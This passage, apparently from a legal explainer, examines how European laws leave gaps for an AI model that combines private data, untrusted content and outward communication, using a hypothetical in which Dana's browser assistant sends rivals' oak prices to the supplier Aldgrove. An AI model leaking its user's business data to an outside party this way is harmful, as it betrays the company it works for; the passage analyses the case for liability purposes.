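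None of these European laws has a specific rule for an assistant that combines private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate outward. A company's duties depend on whether the data is personal, whether the use is high-risk and what kind of product the assistant is. Suppose Dana's assistant runs in a browser and sends Aldgrove its rivals' oak prices. The prices aren't personal data, comparing suppliers isn't a high-risk use, the Cyber Resilience Act probably doesn't cover the assistant, and a company can't claim under the Product Liability Directive. The furniture maker could sue Aldgrove if it found out. Otherwise, it would mostly have to rely on its contract with the vendor.
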